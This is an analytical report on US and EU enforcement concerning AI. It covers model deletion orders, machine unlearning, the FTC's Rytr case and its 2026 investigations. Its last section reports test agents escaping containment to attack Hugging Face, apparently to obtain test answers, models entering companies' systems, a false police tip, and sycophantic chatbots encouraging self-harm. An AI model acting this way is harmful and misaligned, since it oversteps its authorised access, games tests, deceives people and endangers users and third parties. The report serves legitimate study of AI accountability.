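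Approximate unlearning avoids retraining altogether. The developer alters the finished model to reduce the influence of the tainted photos. In one method, it reverses the usual training step so that the model gets worse at those photos, then trains briefly on clean ones to repair the damage. The aim is a model like the one that full retraining would have produced. Since training involves chance, such as the order in which the program processes the photos, researchers compare probabilities. A formal guarantee says that for any set S of possible models,

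P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce every possible model with equal probability, which is called exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Researchers can prove guarantees of this kind for some simple models. For large neural networks they mostly have to rely on tests.

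Even a perfect guarantee might not satisfy an order like Everalbum's, because whether a model counts as "Affected Work Product" depends on how the company developed it. Altering the model afterwards does not change that history.

### Checking that a firm has deleted a model

It is hard to prove that a company has no copy left. In Everalbum's case, the FTC relied mainly on sworn statements. It could also demand records, interview staff who agreed to talk, and send its own people to pose as customers. According to Biometric Update, the company said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the settlement became final. It confirmed the deletion in a compliance report in January 2022. Mintz concludes from this report that FTC orders have led companies to destroy algorithms. That is probably right, since a false statement would have exposed the company to further penalties, but the evidence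 is the company's own statement.

Good records would make an outside check possible. A developer could log which photos it used in each training run. It could also keep a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for every dataset and model. An auditor could then trace which models used the wrongly obtained photos, or repeat a run from the logged data and compare the result with the model the developer now uses.

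An auditor could also test the model itself. If it makes markedly fewer errors on the tainted photos than on similar photos it never trained on, it has probably retained something from them. Finding no such difference is much weaker evidence that it retained nothing, because a model can learn general patterns from a photo without memorising it. The test also wouldn't find an old copy of the model on another server. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal whether the model still depends on the tainted photos, because a face matcher may work about equally well with or without 2% of its photos.

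### The argument for deletion

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a former FTC commissioner and acting chair, compared this remedy to the agency's routine practice of making companies give up money they made by selling products deceptively. She argued that a company that collected data illegally should likewise not profit from the data or from an algorithm developed with it. The comparison isn't exact, because returned money can compensate customers, but deleting a model doesn't give them anything.

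In an early conference draft, *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters (2022) accept that "disgorgement" is an imperfect name for the remedy but want regulators to use it more aggressively. They argue that harms from such models come in layers and are hard to trace to a particular photo or record, so a remedy that required tracing would rarely apply. They also expect deletion to work as a deterrent, because a company that could lose everything it has built from a dataset has a strong reason to record where the data came from and what it told people. They concede that the remedy is blunt and that even an out-of-date privacy policy could contaminate a model.

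Deletion orders would deter some companies more than others. Hutson and Winters write that losing a central model could in effect close a company. An article on LexBlog objects that a large company could probably absorb the loss of a model or two, collect new data through its other services and rebuild within days or weeks. That timescale would be optimistic for the largest models, but large companies would still have more resources to recover.

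Deletion also avoids the question of how much money a loss of privacy is worth, which US privacy law handles badly. It may be available even when monetary remedies are not. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that the FTC's main power to seek court injunctions does not let it make companies give up past profits. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives this ruling because it governs future conduct and involves no payment. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed his article for Jotwell, suspects that commissioners were using deletion partly to replace the power they had lost. That might explain why the orders became more frequent after 2021, but not the order against Cambridge Analytica, which came in 2019.

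### Disproportion and poor fit

Wilf-Townsend's article, *The Deletion Remedy*, nevertheless criticises the FTC's use of this power as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a model trained on any unlawful data must be deleted entirely, however little the data contributed and however useful the model is to others. A large language model trained on an immense body of text might be only slightly less valuable if its developer had left out the unlawful text. He argues that neither law nor the logic of disgorgement would justify deleting such a model.

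Instead he proposes to ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If the share is small, deletion might still be right, depending on how culpable the company was, the hardship to each side, and whether a milder remedy, such as unlearning or an output filter, would be enough. Kaminski objects that this test would bring back the valuation problem that deletion had avoided, and the face matcher example supports her. The tainted photos are 2% of the data, but they could account for far more of the model's value if they were the only ones taken in poor light. To find out, the developer might have to train a second model without them, which is much of the work that a milder remedy is supposed to avoid.

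In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which Kaminski also reviewed, Christina Lee argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. The first focuses on where a model came from and takes away what a wrongdoer gained from unlawful data. The second, like a product recall, removes a product from use because it is likely to hurt people, whether or not anyone did wrong in making it. Lee places Rite Aid's order partly in the second group because the FTC objected to how the company used face matching as well as to its use of the data.

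The distinction matters for harms that wrongly obtained data did not cause. A developer could train a face matcher entirely on photos from willing volunteers, and a shop could still use it to throw out innocent customers. The rationale for disgorgement would not apply to that model, because the developer obtained the photos properly. A recall could still apply. Regulators who recall other products can also start with milder steps, such as a warning label or a repair, before they force a seller to stop production. Lee notes that the EU's AI Act already allows authorities to order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system.

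Lee also doubts that deletion reaches the right company. One firm may collect the data, a second train a model on it, and a third build products on that model. Deletion may then hurt a firm that did nothing wrong and barely affect the wrongdoer. For example, the FTC charged OkCupid with breaking its promise to users, but Clarifai held the models, so an order for OkCupid to delete its own models would not have affected them. The FTC could have required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete them, as it had required Rite Aid to pass on such instructions, but the loss would still have fallen on Clarifai, which it had not accused. Lee accepts that a recall could still be justified if the offence was egregious or the potential harm great.

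### What a deletion order labels

Two face matchers could make the same matches and the same mistakes, even though one developer trained its model on photos that people had provided for that purpose and the other broke a promise to get its photos. Under the data-based remedy, the FTC could order the second developer to delete its model but would have no reason to order the first to do so. The enforcement label therefore records how the developer obtained the data, and a learner given only the models' outputs could not predict it. Using such a label in preference training as a mark against the deleted model's outputs would be a mistake.

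The label is more useful to an AI agent that collects or prepares data for others. It could learn to check what people were told before it uses their photos, to keep photos with different permissions apart, and to ask the developer before it uses them for a new purpose. Even then, the label would have to record the violation, with the remedy recorded separately. If a dataset counted only deleted models as unlawful, it would treat the algorithms that Google and YouTube kept in 2019, and the photos that OkCupid handed over in 2014, as acceptable.

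## Operation AI Comply and the Rytr order that was withdrawn

The FTC has more often pursued companies for what they told customers about AI than for how they obtained training data. On 25 September 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, and Lina Khan, its chair at the time, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Four of the cases were about false promises. In the fifth, the FTC accused Rytr of selling software that wrote fake reviews. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr fifteen months after the announcement.

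### The five cases

| Case | What the FTC alleged | Legal theory | Alleged loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers | Deception | No figure announced | Settlement, $193,000; order final in January 2025 |
| Ascend Ecom | Sold online shops with false promises of income from AI tools; threatened customers who left bad reviews | Deception; unlawful threats over reviews | At least $25 million | Court halted the business and appointed a receiver; suit open in September 2024 |
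| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Sold training and ready-made "AI-powered" shops with false promises of income | Deception; breach of the Business Opportunity Rule and the Consumer Review Fairness Act | No total announced; up to $35,000 per shop | Court halted the business and appointed a receiver; suit open in September 2024 |
| FBA Machine | Sold online shops with "guaranteed" income from AI software | Deception | More than $15.9 million | Court halted the business and appointed a receiver; suit open in September 2024 |
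| Rytr | Sold an AI tool that wrote customer reviews | Means and instrumentalities; unfairness | No figure announced | Order final in December 2024; set aside in December 2025 |

Three of the five defendants sold online shops. FTC staff called these cases "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to the law firm Reed Smith, because this kind of fraud is much older than the AI in the advertisements. Ascend Ecom charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open shops on sites such as Amazon and Walmart, and had them spend tens of thousands more on stock. It promised a five-figure monthly income by the second year, but almost nobody received it. FBA Machine was the new name of a scheme whose earlier customers had demanded refunds and sued. Ecommerce Empire Builders advertised earnings of $10,000 a month without evidence, and DataGuidance (2024) reports that its contracts barred customers from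 making any statement about the company.

In each of these cases a federal court temporarily stopped the business and put a receiver in charge. A temporary order isn't a final judgment, so the enforcement labels at that stage were based on the FTC's allegations. The cases also have little to do with AI. If the sellers had removed the words "AI-powered" from every advertisement, their promises of income would still have been false. An AI agent that writes sales copy could learn from these cases, or from frauds that never mentioned AI, that before promising anyone an income it should ask what earlier customers had earned.

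### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay advertised its AI as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it would let people sue for assault without hiring a lawyer and produce valid legal documents "in no time". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and that the company had not hired or retained any lawyers.

Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, given only the customer's email address. DoNotPay suggested that the violations it found could otherwise cost a business $125,000 in legal fees, but the FTC said the feature didn't work.

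The Commission approved the complaint and settlement 5–0. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It may no longer claim that its service can replace a professional unless it has evidence. In December 2025, the present Commission cited the case as an example of the enforcement it would continue.

The FTC's announcement gives no error rate for the chatbot, and the charge did not depend on one. The charge concerned DoNotPay's advertising, which said the product could do a lawyer's job when the company had done nothing to find out whether this was true. DoNotPay could have faced a similar charge even if its untested chatbot had given excellent legal advice.

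The case would apply more directly to an AI system that made such claims itself. *Operation AI Comply* (2024), a blog post by FTC staff about the sweep, picked out DoNotPay's promise of "ironclad" documents. A chatbot that told a user the contract it had just written was ironclad would be making the same promise, and a developer could reasonably tell raters to mark that answer down.

### An AI that never listened

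The FTC has continued to bring such cases under the Trump administration. *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), an article from the marketing news site PPC Land, mentions one against Air AI Techs over claims about how well its conversational AI handled customer service.

A case against Cox Media Group, a US media and marketing company, ended in August 2026. From 2023, Cox sold small businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening". It claimed that the service used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices in real time, so that a business could advertise to people in its area who were talking about something it sold. According to the FTC, Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and no AI was listening to conversations. The service also failed to place advertisements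 accurately in the areas that customers had chosen.

The firms also claimed that the people whose conversations they used had "opted in", because anyone who installs an app must accept its terms of service. The FTC rejected this, saying that clicking through compulsory terms is not opt-in consent to the use of voice recordings from inside someone's home.

The Commission made the three orders final on 26 August by a vote of 2–0, as PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight over fake AI* (2026) reports. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other firms $25,000 each. The total of $930,000 will go towards compensating Cox's customers. For twenty years the firms may not misrepresent what their advertising services do, and when they make a claim about voice data, consent or location, they must keep any evidence that contradicts it. None of them admitted wrongdoing. PPC Land adds that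 in March 2026 a federal appeals court vacated an FTC order against the software company Intuit that had been issued through the agency's in-house process, though the weakness the court found does not obviously affect settlements.

If a dataset recorded only that the companies behind Active Listening broke the law by selling AI surveillance that did not work, an AI system trained on it might conclude that they should have made it work. The FTC said that if the service had functioned as advertised, collecting and using voice data without adequate consent would also have violated Section 5. The FTC charged no one with this because it never happened, so the remark carries less weight than a charge. But an AI agent asked by a client to build such a service would find the remark more useful than the charge the FTC did bring.

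### Counting the cases by class

When it announced the sweep, the FTC also listed five earlier cases. One was Rite Aid. Automators was another online-shop scheme. NGL Labs had allegedly claimed that AI moderated its anonymous messaging app, which it marketed to children. CRI Genetics had allegedly claimed that an AI algorithm did its genetic matching. Career Step had allegedly used AI to help persuade people to enrol in bogus career training. If the three Active Listening complaints count as one case, there are twelve cases to classify: these five, the five in the sweep, Air AI and Active Listening.

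| Class | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| (a) False claims about AI | DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Automators, NGL Labs, CRI Genetics, Air AI, Active Listening | 9 |
| (b) Careless use by a deployer | Rite Aid | 1 |
| (c) Wrongly obtained training data | None | 0 |
| (d) Harmful conduct by the system itself | Rytr | 1 |
| Outside the four classes | Career Step | 1 |

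These are not all of the FTC's AI cases. Everalbum and the other deletion orders, for example, would add to class (c). The FTC also chose which cases to bring, so the numbers do not measure how common each kind of harm is. Career Step used AI to contact consumers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. That case fits none of the classes because the AI presumably did what the company wanted.

Rytr's place in class (d) is debatable because what the tool wrote caused harm only if a customer posted it. Rytr is still the only one of the twelve cases that was mainly about an AI system's output, and it is the one whose order the FTC withdrew.

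### The charges against Rytr

Rytr had sold an AI writing assistant since April 2021 and advertised "Testimonial & Review" as one of its uses. Subscribers could type in a few general words and receive a detailed review, with no limit on how many they generated.

The FTC objected mainly to details that subscribers had not supplied. Suppose a subscriber typed "dentist, friendly, quick" and the tool wrote about a dentist who repaired a cracked molar in twenty minutes on a Saturday. Anyone who posted this review would almost certainly be posting something false, and a reader might choose a dentist because of it. According to the FTC, some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews, and a few had produced tens of thousands.

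Rytr itself did not post any reviews, as the law firm Parker Poe points out in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025). The FTC therefore relied on the theory of means and instrumentalities, under which a firm is liable for supplying others with the tools to deceive. It also charged Rytr with unfairness, alleging that the service was likely to fill the market with fake reviews, which would hurt consumers and honest competitors.

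The FTC weighed the benefits by asserting that the service had little or no legitimate use. Inside Privacy quotes the agency's conclusion that the service's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews.

Rytr agreed to settle without admitting liability. The settlement barred it for twenty years from selling or advertising any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, but allowed it to keep selling a general writing assistant. The commissioners voted three to two for the settlement in September 2024, and the same majority made the order final on 16 December.

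### The dissents

The two who voted no, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, each wrote a dissent and joined the other's. According to Reed Smith's summary, their argument on unfairness was that the majority had described a possible injury without alleging that the tool had injured anyone. They also argued that the majority had failed to weigh the benefits to honest users, although the complaint seemed to acknowledge that Rytr's products saved people time.

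They also thought the majority had applied the theory of means and instrumentalities too broadly. The theory usually applies to a firm that makes a misleading statement and gives it to others to use on consumers, such as a manufacturer that supplies shops with false advertisements. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr made any misleading statement of its own.

Ferguson added that under the majority's theory the FTC could condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or smartphones, because someone will use them to produce a false advertisement. He also warned that such cases could discourage innovation in AI and might violate the First Amendment, which limits government regulation of speech and the tools people use to produce it.

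### How the FTC withdrew the order

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a plan to remove obstacles to American AI, and in July the White House published America's AI Action Plan. As the consumer protection lawyer Anthony DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the plan gave the FTC two tasks. The agency had to review the investigations begun under the previous administration to make sure they did not rely on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also had to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seek to change or set aside any that imposed such a burden.

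According to Inside Privacy, the Rytr decision was the first FTC action to carry out the plan. Reed Smith calls the case an obvious choice, since the arguments were already in the dissents. By then Ferguson was chairman, Holyoak had left, and Mark Meador was the only other commissioner. On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to set the order aside.

Rytr consented to the withdrawal and waived its right to the usual notice of a proposed change and a chance to respond. Nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend the old order. Rytr had not contested the charges in 2024 either, so opposing sides never argued over either decision, and no judge ruled on them.

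In FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the Commission described three situations in which it and the courts have accepted a means-and-instrumentalities charge:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

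The Commission found that the complaint described none of them. Rytr had not written any deceptive marketing itself. Its tool was not inherently deceptive, because someone could use it to draft an honest review and then edit the text. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated very large numbers of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published one, or that Rytr knew or should have known that these users were using the reviews to deceive people.

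The Commission concluded that the unfairness charge failed too. The complaint had not shown that substantial injury was likely, and it offered no evidence that the service had almost no legitimate use. The Commission thought consumers generally benefit from new tools, even though almost all tools can be used illegally.

Its argument about innovation depended on these legal conclusions. If Rytr had not broken the law, the ban protected nobody, and any burden it placed on the AI industry was unjustified.

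About half an hour after the announcement, according to Reed Smith, the FTC said it had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews. The agency still treated fake reviews as unlawful, but it had changed its view of when the maker of a writing tool is responsible for them.

### Which Commission had the better argument?

The 2025 Commission was right that the FTC never connected Rytr's tool to a single published review, which was the biggest gap in the case. Investigators could have compared some of the generated texts with reviews online, or asked the heaviest users what they had done with the texts. Still, someone who generates tens of thousands of reviews is very unlikely to be describing their own purchases, and those numbers could support an argument that Rytr had reason to know what was happening.

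Ferguson's comparison with pencils is less convincing. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's tool added false details that its user had not provided, such as a cracked molar, and it did so in a feature that Rytr offered specifically for reviews. The 2025 order also counts against the original charge that the tool could produce detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. Those features would help an honest reviewer a little, but would help someone writing fake reviews much more.

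The ban was also too broad, because it would have stopped Rytr from offering even a service that asked customers about their actual experience and added nothing to their answers. An order against invented details would have allowed that service and addressed most of the harm the FTC had described.

EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) welcomed all of Operation AI Comply, including the action against Rytr, and called for safeguards on generative AI such as independent audits. *No More Rytr's Block*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit on the withdrawal of the Rytr order, concludes that the FTC now largely rejects liability for the provider of a neutral tool unless the provider knows, or has reason to know, that customers will use it unlawfully.

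The Active Listening orders are consistent with this narrower approach. The FTC charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox the means and instrumentalities to deceive its customers, because they had supplied misleading marketing material, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. The Rytr dissenters had said the theory was for this kind of conduct.

### One set of facts, two labels

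The FTC based both Rytr decisions on the same complaint. In December 2024 it treated the conduct described in the complaint as a violation of Section 5, and a year later it decided that the complaint did not describe a violation. Anyone compiling a dataset of enforcement labels would have to decide how to handle the conflicting decisions.

Suppose they included both outcomes without dates, and a developer trained a model to estimate the probability p that the conduct was unlawful. A common way to train such a model is to minimise its log loss, which for these two examples adds up to

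−ln(p) − ln(1 − p).

The sum is smallest when p is 0.5, so the model would learn to give even odds. The two Commissions disagreed about what the facts meant in law and what else the FTC would have had to allege, but anyone who used the model might think the facts themselves were unclear.

Keeping only the later decision would create a different problem, because it could suggest that Rytr's conduct was lawful, when "not shown to be unlawful" would be closer. The FTC did write that Rytr's services "did not violate Section 5", but its reasoning mostly supports the narrower conclusion that the complaint lacked necessary allegations. If investigators had found emails in which Rytr's managers discussed customers who were posting fake reviews, the company would probably have been liable under the 2025 Commission's own test.

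A dataset could also include only the earlier decision by accident, because many web pages about the case date from 2024. For example, Inside Global Tech's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI-Enabled Products* (2024) describes the charges and the proposed settlement, which was accurate at the time.

Each label therefore needs at least a date, an issuer and a stated reason. The date and issuer would let a model distinguish a change of policy from noise. But a model that relied on them alone would mainly learn to predict the views of the commissioners in office. A company's lawyers might want that prediction, but it's a poor guide to whether fake reviews hurt people.

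The reasons are more useful because the two Commissions agreed on a lot. Neither defended fake reviews, and both accepted that a supplier can sometimes be liable for a customer's deception. If a user asks an AI agent for 500 reviews from customers who don't exist, the agent has every reason to know what they are for, so the request is unacceptable under both decisions. If a patient asks it to tidy up her account of her own visit to the dentist, the 2025 Commission would not object, and the 2024 majority's main concern would not apply as long as the agent added no details of its own. The labels conflict mainly in cases between these, where a tool invents plausible details and its maker doesn't know what the user will do with them.

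### The proposed statement on steering AI outputs

A date is not enough when two authorities disagree at the same time, as they may soon do over attempts to correct bias in AI systems. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded with the proposed policy statement of July 2026 on undisclosed ideological steering.

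AI companies advertise their systems as tools that aim for the best and most accurate answer, and the FTC treats this as an implied promise, as PPC Land explains. In the FTC's example, a developer breaks that promise by secretly training a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts.

According to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits would not count as deception, and neither would blocking illegal content. A company could also pursue other goals if it disclosed them prominently to users, but a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

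The main state law at issue is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, whose original version required measures against algorithmic discrimination. In the FTC's view, such a law could push developers to distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for uneven results between groups. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that a company could be guilty of deception even if it steered its system to comply with a state law. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

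Suppose a developer sells landlords a tool that predicts which applicants will miss rent payments, and finds that it rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The developer adjusts the scores to reduce the gap without telling anyone. A state regulator might consider this a reasonable precaution against discrimination, while the FTC might consider it a hidden departure from accuracy. A dataset could then contain two current but opposite labels for the same adjustment.

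The developer could avoid much of this conflict by telling the landlords about the adjustment. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Kevin Moriarty (2026) argues against the FTC that complying with both laws is not impossible if a company can do so by disclosing what it does. That leaves the FTC with the weaker argument that the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. Moriarty, who advised Khan when she chaired the FTC, notes that Ferguson called this doctrine "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

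In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, accuses the FTC of assuming that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate. The objection is clearly right about some systems. If a face matcher makes more mistakes about Black customers than about White ones, a developer who reduces those mistakes makes it more accurate. The tool for landlords is a harder case, because the adjustment might make its predictions worse.

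EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal. The group argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vague wording would let officials put improper pressure on developers. Moriarty reads the legal analysis more narrowly, as covering what companies claim about their models. On his reading, companies could still build a chatbot with political views, provided they don't suggest that it has none. But the FTC finds an implied claim of neutrality in the way companies ordinarily advertise AI, so a company that built such a chatbot would need a prominent disclaimer.

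Moriarty also points out that a future Commission could apply the same reasoning to very different conduct. Users might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's. If so, a company whose chatbot secretly favoured its advertisers could also be deceiving users.

Colorado has since replaced its law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC has said it raises many of the same concerns. The AI company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, and a federal court ordered the state not to enforce that law, or any law amending it, until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge. No federal court has yet decided whether Section 5 overrides a law like Colorado's.

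In early September, PYMNTS reported that the FTC had given no date for a final version of its proposed statement. Even a final version would not create new legal obligations, and the proposal does not accuse any company. A dataset of enforcement cases should therefore store the proposal separately, as a statement of how one agency intends to read the law.

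## Investigations into what AI systems themselves did

In 2025 and 2026, authorities also questioned and sued AI companies over specific things their systems did, whereas the FTC's proposed statement on steering contains no accusations. Some were chatbots whose answers allegedly harmed users, and others were agents that reached computers outside their authorised scope while their developers were testing them. By early December 2026, none of the actions in the table was known to have ended in a judgment or an order.

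| Date | Authority | Action | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | FTC | Questions to seven companies about companion chatbots | Study |
| June 2026 | Florida | Suit against OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT | Complaint |
| August 2026 | European AI Office | First requests for information to AI developers | Request |
| 30 September 2026 | FTC | Confirmation of a probe of AI developers | Investigation |
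| 14 October 2026 | FTC | Civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight US states | Separate suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT | Complaints |
| 26 October 2026 | FTC | Demand for testimony from Anthropic executives | Investigation |
| 16 November 2026 | California | Suit against OpenAI over its test agents | Complaint |

### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when agents running on them left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity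 test. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or its services.

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during security tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions another case, revealed in October, in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip.

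These incidents belong to class (d), harmful conduct by the system itself. The official actions that followed are all directed at companies.

### Harm to chatbot users

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner in conversation. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel information for a study, even from companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC used the same power to ask five companies about investments in AI developers, and said findings from these studies can inform later actions.

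Forty-two state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and cited at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Office of the Attorney General accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks.

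Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each filing separately in its own courts. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* lists them as Arizona, whose attorney general is a Democrat, and Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, whose attorneys general are Republicans. Florida had sued earlier and California sued later, bringing the total to ten states.

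The states argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that it therefore reinforced delusions, encouraged dangerous behaviour and coached some users to harm themselves or others. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Although the alleged harms came from ChatGPT's outputs, much of the legal case is about how OpenAI advertised it. A court could rule for a state because OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers when it was not, without deciding what the chatbot should have said to a distressed teenager. A developer would need to know that to train a better chatbot.

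OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying, "No system is perfect."

Some of the October suits also concern more than the chatbot. The Kansas complaint describes agents that hacked other companies and deceived their users. Arkansas wants the court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

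### The FTC's demands

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had both used to analyse incidents with their agents. The FTC has not accused METR of anything and may only want its evidence.

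Two weeks later, on the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the demands cover documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but would not confirm whether OpenAI was among them. As of early November it had not announced charges against either company.

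The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is at least considering deception. To prove it, the agency would need to show a misleading claim that was likely to affect consumers' choices. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help may not care how its developer runs security tests. But Idaho argues in its complaint that OpenAI led people to trust ChatGPT more and use it more by presenting itself as responsible.

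An unfairness claim would require substantial injury to consumers, but the main victim in July was a company. The FTC could point to the customers whose datasets the agents accessed, or argue that such testing is likely to injure people later. It would then have to show that the harm outweighs the tests' benefits.

OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively with the FTC. Anthropic warned investors in its application to list its shares that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

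### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which attributes the agents' actions to the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with models, even though it assured the public that it strictly controlled these sessions. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

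The state is suing for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and so overlaps with much of Section 5. On public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing could hurt companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. Its main complaint is that OpenAI ran the tests in an insecure environment. OpenAI could answer that a developer has to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do at its worst, and that this knowledge protects the public. That is a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't excuse running them without a secure environment.

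According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK cautions that the figure counts losses of control that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents. Pusateri's point may be a fair objection to Bonta's choice of defendant, but it is a weak defence to the charge, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

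### The European requests for information

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is probably better placed to know, because he is a lawyer who represents such developers before the Office. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

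The Commission did not name the recipients at the time. In October Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting, says the requests concerned the summer's hacking incidents and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests. The subject Virkkunen described matches that of the August requests, but Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Office acted on the advice of its scientific panel, which she had convened on 9 October.

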